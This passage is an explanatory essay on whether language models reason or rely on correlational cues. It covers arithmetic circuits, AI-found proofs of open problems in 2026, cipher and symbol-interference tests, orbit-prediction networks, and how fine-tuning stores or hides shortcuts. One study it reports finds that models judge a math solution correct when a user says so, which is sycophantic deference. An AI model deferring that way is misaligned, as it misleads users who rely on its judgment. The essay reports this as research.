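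The results are good evidence that a model uses the same machinery for arithmetic in word problems and bare expressions, but weaker evidence about how it decides which operation a story requires. The word problems came from several templates per operation, and a word such as "more" often accompanies addition. A model could use that cue to choose the operation and still do the calculation by a general procedure. Problems in which the cue suggests the wrong operation would help test for this. For example, "Anna has 6 cows, 4 more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" contains "more" but requires subtraction.

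Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap between expressions and word problems to memorisation. They also suggest that the ability may appear abruptly as models grow. A comparison of two models from one family can't establish this, and the smaller one had trouble learning the complicated rules even on expressions. The comparison still fits the assumption about capacity, because the model that learned more also transferred more of what it learned to word problems.

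### Evidence from inside models and from their training data

In an earlier study, *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues looked for the procedure inside the network. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The problems mentioned quantities that the answer did not need, and the solutions left these out, so a model had to identify the necessary quantities before it started writing. The models did so almost without error, even on problems with more operations than any they had trained on.

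Ye and colleagues then froze a model and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values. Before the model wrote its first step, the probe could predict which quantities the model would need. When the model included a step for an unnecessary quantity, the probe had often already marked that quantity as necessary. This suggests that the model used the information, although altering the internal values would test this more directly. Like the later SimpleLogic models, these models learned one task from reliable written steps, so the experiment is better evidence of what training can achieve than of what pretraining on internet text does achieve.

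In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models with ordinary pretraining, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. They used influence functions to estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if training had given more or less weight to each of five million pretraining documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. Many showed the method as a formula or as code, and the same documents tended to matter for every question of a given type.

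That is roughly what the argument from variety predicts, since a document about finding the slope of a line helps with any two points. But five million documents are a small sample of a pretraining collection, so the answers may have appeared elsewhere. The questions were also simple, and a model can learn either a rigid template or a general method from a worked example. Both studies predate current reasoning models. Vompa and Tammet's newer finding that intermediate conclusions become readable inside deeper networks also fits this argument, but it is again uncertain whether the network uses them.

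### Proofs of open problems

A model may have seen the answers to any test whose answers are known. Open problems mostly avoid this risk because they have no known solution to memorize. A formal proof is also a much stricter test than an answer alone. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, so a model can't get an invalid argument accepted by relying on a cue that merely correlates with true statements.

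In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with proofs that their models had found. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the hypothesis as the claim that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. In the new algorithms, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows.

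According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. The company's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic and OpenAI both checked their results in Lean. Lean verifies only the theorem as it is formally stated, so the statement needs checking too. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it has no practical use, though this has no bearing on how the models found it.

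This was one of many such results. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spaced, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. The largest single release was OpenAI's on October 6, which covered 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes it to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs and only 21% were counterexamples, which might be easier to reach by trying many candidates. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

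This went far beyond what informed people such as Fortnow had expected. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he quotes a 2022 article of his, which noted that machine learning seemed unable to multiply large numbers. He had thought AI would take a long time to become able to fill in the details of his informal proofs, and had not imagined that it would find the proofs itself. He still doubts that AI will find the techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in his field.

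One objection is that the models recombine known techniques. Supporters of this view don't need the techniques to be new, because a large part of what they mean by reasoning is recognising where a method applies and making it work there. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes an example. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as possible, and he called both solutions "deeply creative". The model had probably learned the trick from the literature, but the literature didn't show that it would solve those problems.

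Unpublished material in the training data would be a more serious problem. A commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) wrote that several mathematicians had traced one of the papers to their own private chat with an AI. The commenter gave no evidence. Even if the story is true, one paper would explain little about the other results.

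The proofs are much better evidence that large models can reason than that varied training taught them to. Neither company compared models that differed only in how varied their training was, and the proofs don't show how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed.

### Whether sampling explains the proofs

A system that makes many attempts and keeps whatever a checker accepts can succeed with a very unreliable model. If each attempt independently works with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

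1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model that is right 1% of the time has a probability of over 99% of being right at least once in 500 attempts. Some of the 2026 results followed long searches. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis without success. After a second prompt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new bound for a related quantity. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 agents, according to a Scientific American report quoted by Slashdot. Companies also don't always report their failures. OpenAI announced ten results that August, each costing under $2,000, and Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

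Repeated sampling helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of producing a good attempt. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens before it had the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. If even a rough attempt takes 1,000 tokens, it made at most 14,000 attempts. Suppose the proof depended on only ten choices of direction, with ten plausible options each. Choosing at random would get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts, so the chance of success in 14,000 attempts would be about 1 in 700,000. If Anthropic had made a thousand such runs and published only the successful one, the chance that any run succeeded would still be about 1 in 700. To expect one success in 14,000 attempts, the model would have to pick the right option about 38% of the time at each choice, instead of 10%. A real proof probably involves far more choices, which makes random search even less plausible.

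The calculation would fail if the model got feedback after each choice on whether that choice was right, because random search could then settle the choices one at a time, in about 100 tries. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps prove the theorem. Other checks, such as trying an idea on small cases, can give some guidance, but the model has to come up with them and interpret the results.

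Large teams of agents were not necessary either. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of computing per result, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. One agent can try many ideas in that time, so search could still have contributed to the results, but the amount of computing limits how much.

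The objection does succeed against a different inference, that a model's answers are reliable because it has solved some problems. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), published in Computational Complexity the day after the release, made the same point. A 9% success rate is astonishing for famous open problems, but a mathematician who gave the model one of them would still usually get no solution, and without a checker might not know which attempts to trust.

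A team of mathematicians set up a test called First Proof, which gives a better idea of reliability because outsiders chose the problems and counted the failures. A pilot round in February 2026 had mixed results, and the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. The second round, in June, admitted only publicly available models. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes ten research-level problems from many areas of mathematics. Thirty mathematicians graded the answers (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*) and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair.

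ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten, depending on how the graders treated borderline answers. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven using the same ChatGPT model, which could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. Howlett adds that a basic language model often gives up on an unsolved problem or invents a solution, and that developers use other models to check its work and push it to continue. Much of the difference between systems therefore came from checking and persistence. The systems used models that were public in June, so the scores understate what the best systems could do by the autumn, but a model used without such checking may do worse.

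Checking also limits what the proofs imply about ordinary benchmarks. In a proof search, it removes attempts in which the model followed a misleading cue. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives full credit whenever the cue happens to lead to the right answer. The same model could therefore find a new proof under checking and still use a cue to answer an easier question, if the question offered one and nothing made the model look beyond it.

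## The view that models mix partial procedures, so reasoning is a matter of degree

Neither of the first two views easily explains how a model can prove a new theorem and still follow a cue on an easier question. The third view does, because it holds that a model can both rely on correlations and reason to some degree. On this view, how well a model reasons depends on how much of a task its partial procedures cover and how reliably they combine.

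Some of these procedures rely on facts that hold whatever the training data contain, rather than on correlations. For example, an even number minus an even number is always even. A network that uses this fact on 226 − 68 can rule out odd answers, although the fact alone doesn't give the answer. Other procedures, such as preferring answers that read like ordinary text, only correlate with correct answers. The most detailed evidence for such mixtures comes from arithmetic, where researchers have traced how networks produce their answers.

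### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers built a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's internal values with 30 million units that are easier to label. They traced which units influenced which on a given prompt, then tested these links by suppressing or swapping the corresponding patterns in the original model.

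On 36 + 59, the model followed two paths in parallel. One path used approximate sizes, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, and a memorised table entry for 6 and 9 gave "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Each path computes only partial information about the sum. In this simplified form, the method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the right answer. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is 10 too small. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, but that mistake can only make an answer too small, and only in sums that require carrying, while a poor estimate could make the answer to any sum too large or too small. The two methods would therefore produce different patterns of error, even if they were equally accurate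 overall.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced this longer conversation, they found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of academic citations, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. A cue tied to the appearance of arithmetic questions would not produce this result. The model had a narrow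 procedure that it could use wherever it was needed.

The same study found a shortcut working alongside a two-step inference. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model derived "Texas" and then "Austin", but it also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer despite the shortcut.

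These results are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small fraction of what the model did. The swaps are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but they don't show how often the model relies on them.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a similar conclusion about four older models, including Llama 3 8B. They gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's internal values with those from a different arithmetic prompt, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern.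 One neuron, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180.

Such crude rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68, and one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180 while another favours even answers. That leaves 16 candidates. A third neuron favours numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, which reduces the list to 152, 158, 164, 170 and 176. A fourth favours numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5, which leaves only 158, the correct answer. In the real network, each neuron raises the scores of the numbers it favours rather than eliminating the others, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

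To test whether the neurons worked this way, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons associated with one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The third view predicts this kind of localised damage. Some of the relevant answers remained correct, partly because several other rules still supported them.

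Another failed prediction was that the model might get a sum wrong because too few rules applied to it. The sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right, though the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower. So errors seem to come from rules that work weakly or miss cases they should cover, and counting the rules would not predict them.

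The set of rules also grew gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different points in training, the researchers found many of the final rules in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy they examined. They found no sign of a general method that competed with the rules or later replaced them.

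Other networks seem to learn a general method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network on six-digit addition and worked out the algorithm it used. They then copied the relevant parts into a new network and trained it mostly on subtraction. The new network used those parts for both addition and subtraction. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied read each number up to a certain size as a single token. The schoolbook method needs separate digits, so a model that reads digits one at a time might learn something closer to it.

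Even for models with ordinary pretraining, researchers disagree about how to describe the way they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by combining rotations, as on a clock. On a dial with ten positions, moving 6 positions and then 9 more makes one and a half turns and ends at 5. A neuron that responds to every tenth number could be part of such a mechanism. Neurons that seem to follow separate rules might therefore be carrying out a single method together.

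### Answers that are more probable as text

McCoy, who led the HANS study, and four colleagues looked for the same mixture in models' answers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they reasoned that training a model to predict the next token should make it better at producing probable text than improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Reversing a list of words, for instance, takes the same steps whether or not the result is a probable sequence. The language models they tested reversed lists more accurately when the result was probable.

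In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this still held for o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. They had an early version decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Its accuracy was 92% when the decoded message was among the most probable as text and 47% when it was among the least probable. It also tended to write more tokens before answering when the answer was improbable, on this task and the three others they tried.

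They also compared common and rare versions of the same task, such as forming an acronym from the first or the second letter of each word. Earlier models did much worse on some rare versions. The o1 model scored 100% on the common acronyms and 99.9% on the rare ones, though it used far more tokens on the rare ones. A gap in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made tasks harder. In shift ciphers, o1 decoded probable messages about equally well whether the shift was 13 places, which is common on the internet, or 12, which is rare. When the messages were less probable, it did better on the 13-place shift.

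This pattern makes sense if the model weighs its working against what usually occurs in text. Suppose its working favours the right message over a near miss by a factor of w, and ordinary text favours the near miss by a factor of t. The model then gives the right message only if

w > t

If w is 10, the model gives the correct answer over a near miss that is 5 times as probable as text, but not over one that is 20 times as probable. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, w would have no upper limit and text probability would never matter. A model that only guessed plausible text would have a w of 1 and would almost always fail on improbable messages. The o1 results fall between these two cases.

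These results don't rule out that the model follows the rule but makes mistakes. People also find nonsense harder to decode than a sentence, because the sentence helps them notice mistakes. Examining the model's wrong answers would be the best way to distinguish the explanations. If text probability is pulling the model away from its own working, its wrong answers should usually be more probable as text than the right ones. The 47% figure also dates from September 2024, and newer models may decode these ciphers much more accurately.

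### Addition with misleading symbols

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the meaning of symbols interferes with a calculation. Each prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a new symbol to every digit, the plus sign and the equals sign, followed by a sum written in those symbols. The model had to translate the sum and add numbers of three to five digits. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =, so the right answer was 40896, not "Paris".

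The researchers wrote five sums and presented each with five kinds of symbols, ten times per model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Symbols form | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
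| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with De Leeuw and colleagues' conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning. All four models were right at least 94% of the time, although they had almost certainly never seen these dictionaries and no familiar association connects random letter strings to the right digits. They must therefore have applied the dictionary. The lower rows count against the opposite claim, that a model with a working procedure applies it whatever the symbols mean. The models usually still attempted the sum but got it wrong, so the interference affected the calculation as well as the choice of task.

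GPT-4o and r1 have the same score in four of the five rows, which is odd for two such different models and may mean the published data contain an error. Each row used only five sentences, so one troublesome sentence could change a score by 20 points. De Leeuw and colleagues also acknowledge that a phrase such as "answer in one word" could itself have affected the results. A model that obeyed it would skip the written steps and probably add less accurately, which is a different problem from confusion about what the symbols mean. The results for o1 suggest that interference was already small in the best of these models, all of which date from 2024 or early 2025.

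### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A partial procedure can be extremely accurate on the task that produced it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the next positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which relates the force between two bodies to their masses and their distance:

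F = G·m₁m₂/r²

They fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but its predictions at other points were poor. After fine-tuning it on more systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

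Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation is that its force predictions were inaccurate and the program fitted the errors, which would differ between samples. Either way, the network predicted orbits accurately without a usable notion of force. The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal moves. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, its version often had wrong squares but the same legal moves as the real board, so it had kept what it needed to predict the next token.

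They also ran a small test on three leading reasoning models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions of a planet and ten true force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so the difficulty was probably recognising that it applied.

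In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and measured how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal values.

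| Past positions | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler did before Newton. With two, it had little choice but to compute the force. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (F/m)·Δt²

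The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line from the two known positions, so only the force per unit of mass remains to be found. The network that used 100 positions made better long-range predictions because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

An ellipse is a good example of what the third view calls a partial procedure. It correctly describes the orbit of any single planet around a star, so it isn't a spurious correlation, but it would fail if another star passed nearby. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their measurements, like the probes that Ye and colleagues used, show what information the network contained, but not whether its predictions depended on that information.

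### Whether enough heuristics amount to an algorithm

Defenders of the second view can accept all of this and reply that a sufficiently complete set of heuristics is an algorithm. Children also memorise a table of one-digit sums, and schoolbook addition uses that table repeatedly. If a model's partial procedures together give the right answer to every question, it seems arbitrary to deny that the model follows the rule.

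The reply is that an algorithm and a table of memorized answers differ in how they extend to new inputs. Schoolbook addition needs 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and then it works for numbers of any length. A table of complete sums for two numbers of up to n digits needs 10²ⁿ entries, which is 10,000 for two digits and a trillion for six. A set of heuristics is somewhere between the two, because it covers far more sums than anyone could list but isn't guaranteed to work outside the range it was learned from. Failures on rare inputs can therefore distinguish heuristics from an algorithm even if both give the same answers on common inputs.

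Making problems longer is a poor way to look for such failures. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Mehrdad Farajtabar and others at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable complexity and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain level. The paper attributes this partly to a failure to use explicit algorithms. But a model that follows the right algorithm and has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right would complete about 90% of 100-step problems and only 37% of 1,000-step problems. It is more informative to keep the number of steps fixed and vary how familiar the content is, as the cipher experiment did.

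When the steps are held fixed, the three views predict different errors. A model that follows cues should fail wherever the cue is wrong, even on easy questions, while one that follows rules should make errors about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar content. On the third view, errors should cluster where the content is rare and the working is also difficult, and o1's errors roughly fit this pattern. This result supports the third view, but only to a limited extent, because a mixture of procedures can explain almost any score after the fact. The view makes firm predictions only when researchers have identified the procedures in advance, as they have for some arithmetic.

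None of those interviewed for Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* denied that reasoning models produce important correct results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks they do so by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results wrong and blamed a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Tal Linzen, a co-author of the HANS study, said people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning.

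Linzen's criterion lets researchers measure what the two sides disagree about. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings, especially on small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Repeating the cipher test on those systems would help if the ciphers were hard enough to cause errors. If accuracy were then the same for probable and improbable messages, that would support the second view. If the gap returned whenever the task became hard enough, that would mean training had made the procedures work over a wider range but had not removed the influence of text probability.

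## Does supervised fine-tuning remove a correlational feature or cover it?

Whether supervised fine-tuning can correct a model's reliance on a cue depends partly on where the cue came from. A model may pick up a cue in earlier training, as o1 seems to have done with text probability, and keep it through fine-tuning on data where it doesn't help. Fine-tuning can also teach a new cue, as it did when BERT learned word overlap from MNLI. Better fine-tuning data would keep the model from learning a new cue, but may not affect one it already has.

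### Why clean data can leave an old cue in place

*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with a simple model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a cue, x₂ is the core feature, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. Each adjustment to w₁ is proportional to x₁. If the cue never occurs in the fine-tuning data, x₁ is always zero and w₁ keeps its old value, so the cue affects the output again when it reappears. If the fine-tuning data also contain a new cue, the model ends up relying on both cues. Roh and colleagues saw signs of this in a language model fine-tuned to recommend films and products. When the data changed, the fine-tuned model did worse than both the original pretrained model and a model trained only on the fine-tuning data.

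In a real network, many features share the same parameters, so fine-tuning on data without a cue could still indirectly weaken the network's reliance on it. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023). They added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of object, with the box's position indicating the kind. They trained networks on a mixture of images with and without boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks first trained on data with boxes in 80% of the images. For the last column, the researchers replaced the picture but kept the box, and counted the answer that the box indicated as correct.

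| Fine-tuning method | No box | Matching box | Randomly placed box | Random picture, original box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| All layers, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

A network that ignored the box would score nearly the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last. Ordinary fine-tuning produced scores far from these. With a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the network classified 70% of the images correctly when there was no box but still relied on the box whenever there was one, so a test on images without the box would not have revealed the problem.

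A large learning rate did make the networks ignore the box. To see why, Lubana and colleagues mixed the parameters from before and after fine-tuning in varying proportions. After fine-tuning with a small or medium rate, every mixture still classified images with boxes well, which suggests that the network had moved only a short way from its old solution. With a large rate, some mixtures did badly, so the network had reached a different kind of solution. Their own method deliberately makes such mixtures do badly. It also trains the network to represent images of the same object similarly with and without the box, which requires some of the original data. Using a large learning rate instead can destroy useful features from pretraining and make fine-tuning take almost as much computation as starting again.

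Ordinary fine-tuning also worked when the box had been a perfect cue in the original training. In that case the network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had to learn new features to classify the clean images. A partly reliable cue was harder to remove, because the network had already learned enough of the core feature to do well on clean images without changing how it treated the box.

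### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to rely on a correlation by reusing an ability it already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this with small models that count letters. Suppose a model can count the As in a string, and we fine-tune it to count Bs on strings that always have exactly one more B than A. The model can learn to count Bs, or keep counting As and add 1. Both rules give 5 for a string with four As and five Bs. If the string has four As and nine Bs, the right answer is 9, but counting As and adding 1 still gives 5.

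Models that had seen little counting of B in pretraining learned the second rule and were accurate only on strings where the difference held. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, since the original ability remains underneath it. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count A and made the model worse at its new task. A simple classifier could still predict the number of As from the network's internal values.

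They then trained the models to count A again. Models with a wrapper recovered in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had originally learned to count B took about 4,500 and needed a larger learning rate. This difference is modest, so the deletion experiment is better evidence that the old ability had survived.

Whether a model used the wrapper depended on its pretraining. Depending on the model, 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting problems in pretraining required counting B. With 10% or 30%, the models learned to count B properly even when the constant difference held in 80% of the fine-tuning data. With 0.1%, they did so only if the difference did not always hold and the learning rate was high enough. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen whichever existing ability helps most with the new data, and a model is less likely to adopt a cue if it already has a better option.

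Jain and colleagues found similar persistence in small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, using six versions of the training, and then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the version, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Part of the difference arose because some of the fine-tuned models had never entirely stopped writing twists.

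### Evidence from larger language models

More recently, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested both old and new cues in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They used six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, all already given general fine-tuning. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the cue was a user's remark such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, they judged from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was the person's gender.

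They fine-tuned the models on data in which the cue was strongly associated with the answer, then reversed the association in the test. The table gives the average AUROC, which for the first task is the chance that a model rates a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the model nearly always rates the incorrect solution higher. The fine-tuned models in the table were trained to predict only the answers, not the text of the questions.

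| Model and test | Judging solutions | Attorney or paralegal |
|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning, reversed cue | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| No further fine-tuning, cue deleted | 0.619 | 0.785 |
| Fine-tuned with the cue, reversed cue | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned with the cue, cue deleted | 0.662 | 0.942 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data, reversed cue | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The models already agreed with users before this fine-tuning, so the remark was a cue they already used, although they may have learned it in preference training rather than pretraining. Gender was mostly a new cue. Reversing it made little difference without fine-tuning but pushed the models below chance after fine-tuning. On biographies, deleting the gender cue after fine-tuning gave almost the same result as training on balanced data. The models had learned to recognise the two occupations very well, but gender had more influence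 on their answers.

This is roughly what an ideal statistical learner would do with such data. In Matton and colleagues' analysis, the learner multiplies the odds suggested by the rest of the text by

P(cue | first answer) / P(cue | second answer)

Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Being a woman multiplies the odds of being an attorney by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If a woman's job description otherwise favours attorney by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 19, and the learner predicts paralegal. Changing only the names and pronouns to a man's raises the odds to 171 to 1. The average of the two predicted probabilities of attorney is 66%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such an average ranks people exactly as a learner that ignored gender would.

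The results for judging solutions are less clear. After fine-tuning with the cue, the score with the remark deleted rose only from 0.619 to 0.662, while balanced data raised the score on the reversed test to 0.791. The cue may have slowed learning of the core feature, as gradient starvation predicts. But when the models also trained on predicting the question text, the scores were much closer, at 0.659 and 0.688. In both versions, balanced data greatly reduced the influence of an old cue, whereas fine-tuning on clean data had not done so for the images with boxes. The balanced data still contained the user's remarks, but they no longer helped to predict the answer.

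### How fine-tuning stores a new cue

If a model learns a cue during fine-tuning, the cue must affect the change in its parameters. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried to remove it from that change afterwards. They subtracted each table of parameters before fine-tuning from the table after it. A standard method, singular value decomposition, expresses the difference as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

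Each term is a simple pattern of changes, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the terms' sizes in decreasing order. Sun and Troitskii added only the largest terms to the original parameters. This requires no new training and no knowledge of the cue, although they needed labelled test data to decide how many terms to keep.

They applied the method to three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification tasks, including MNLI, and measured the accuracy gap between examples where the cue was right and examples where it was wrong (a − c in the earlier notation). Keeping only 5% to 20% of the terms shrank this gap by 23% to 68% across all twelve combinations of model and task, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract mentions a reduction of up to five times, but 68% is only about three times. Keeping the smallest terms instead quickly ruined accuracy, so the order of the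 terms matters.

Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores widely useful patterns in the large terms and cues in the small ones. But discarding terms also moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned the cues. They say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each effect.

One of their experiments shows that a new cue can cover an ability almost completely. They fine-tuned a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added a marker to every negative review. On a balanced test, the model's accuracy fell from about 87% before fine-tuning to about 51% afterwards, close to the 50% of a model that simply follows the marker. Discarding progressively more of the change made by fine-tuning restored the original accuracy. The fine-tuning data contained nothing false, and the model could already do the task, but the marker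 was perfectly reliable and much easier to use.

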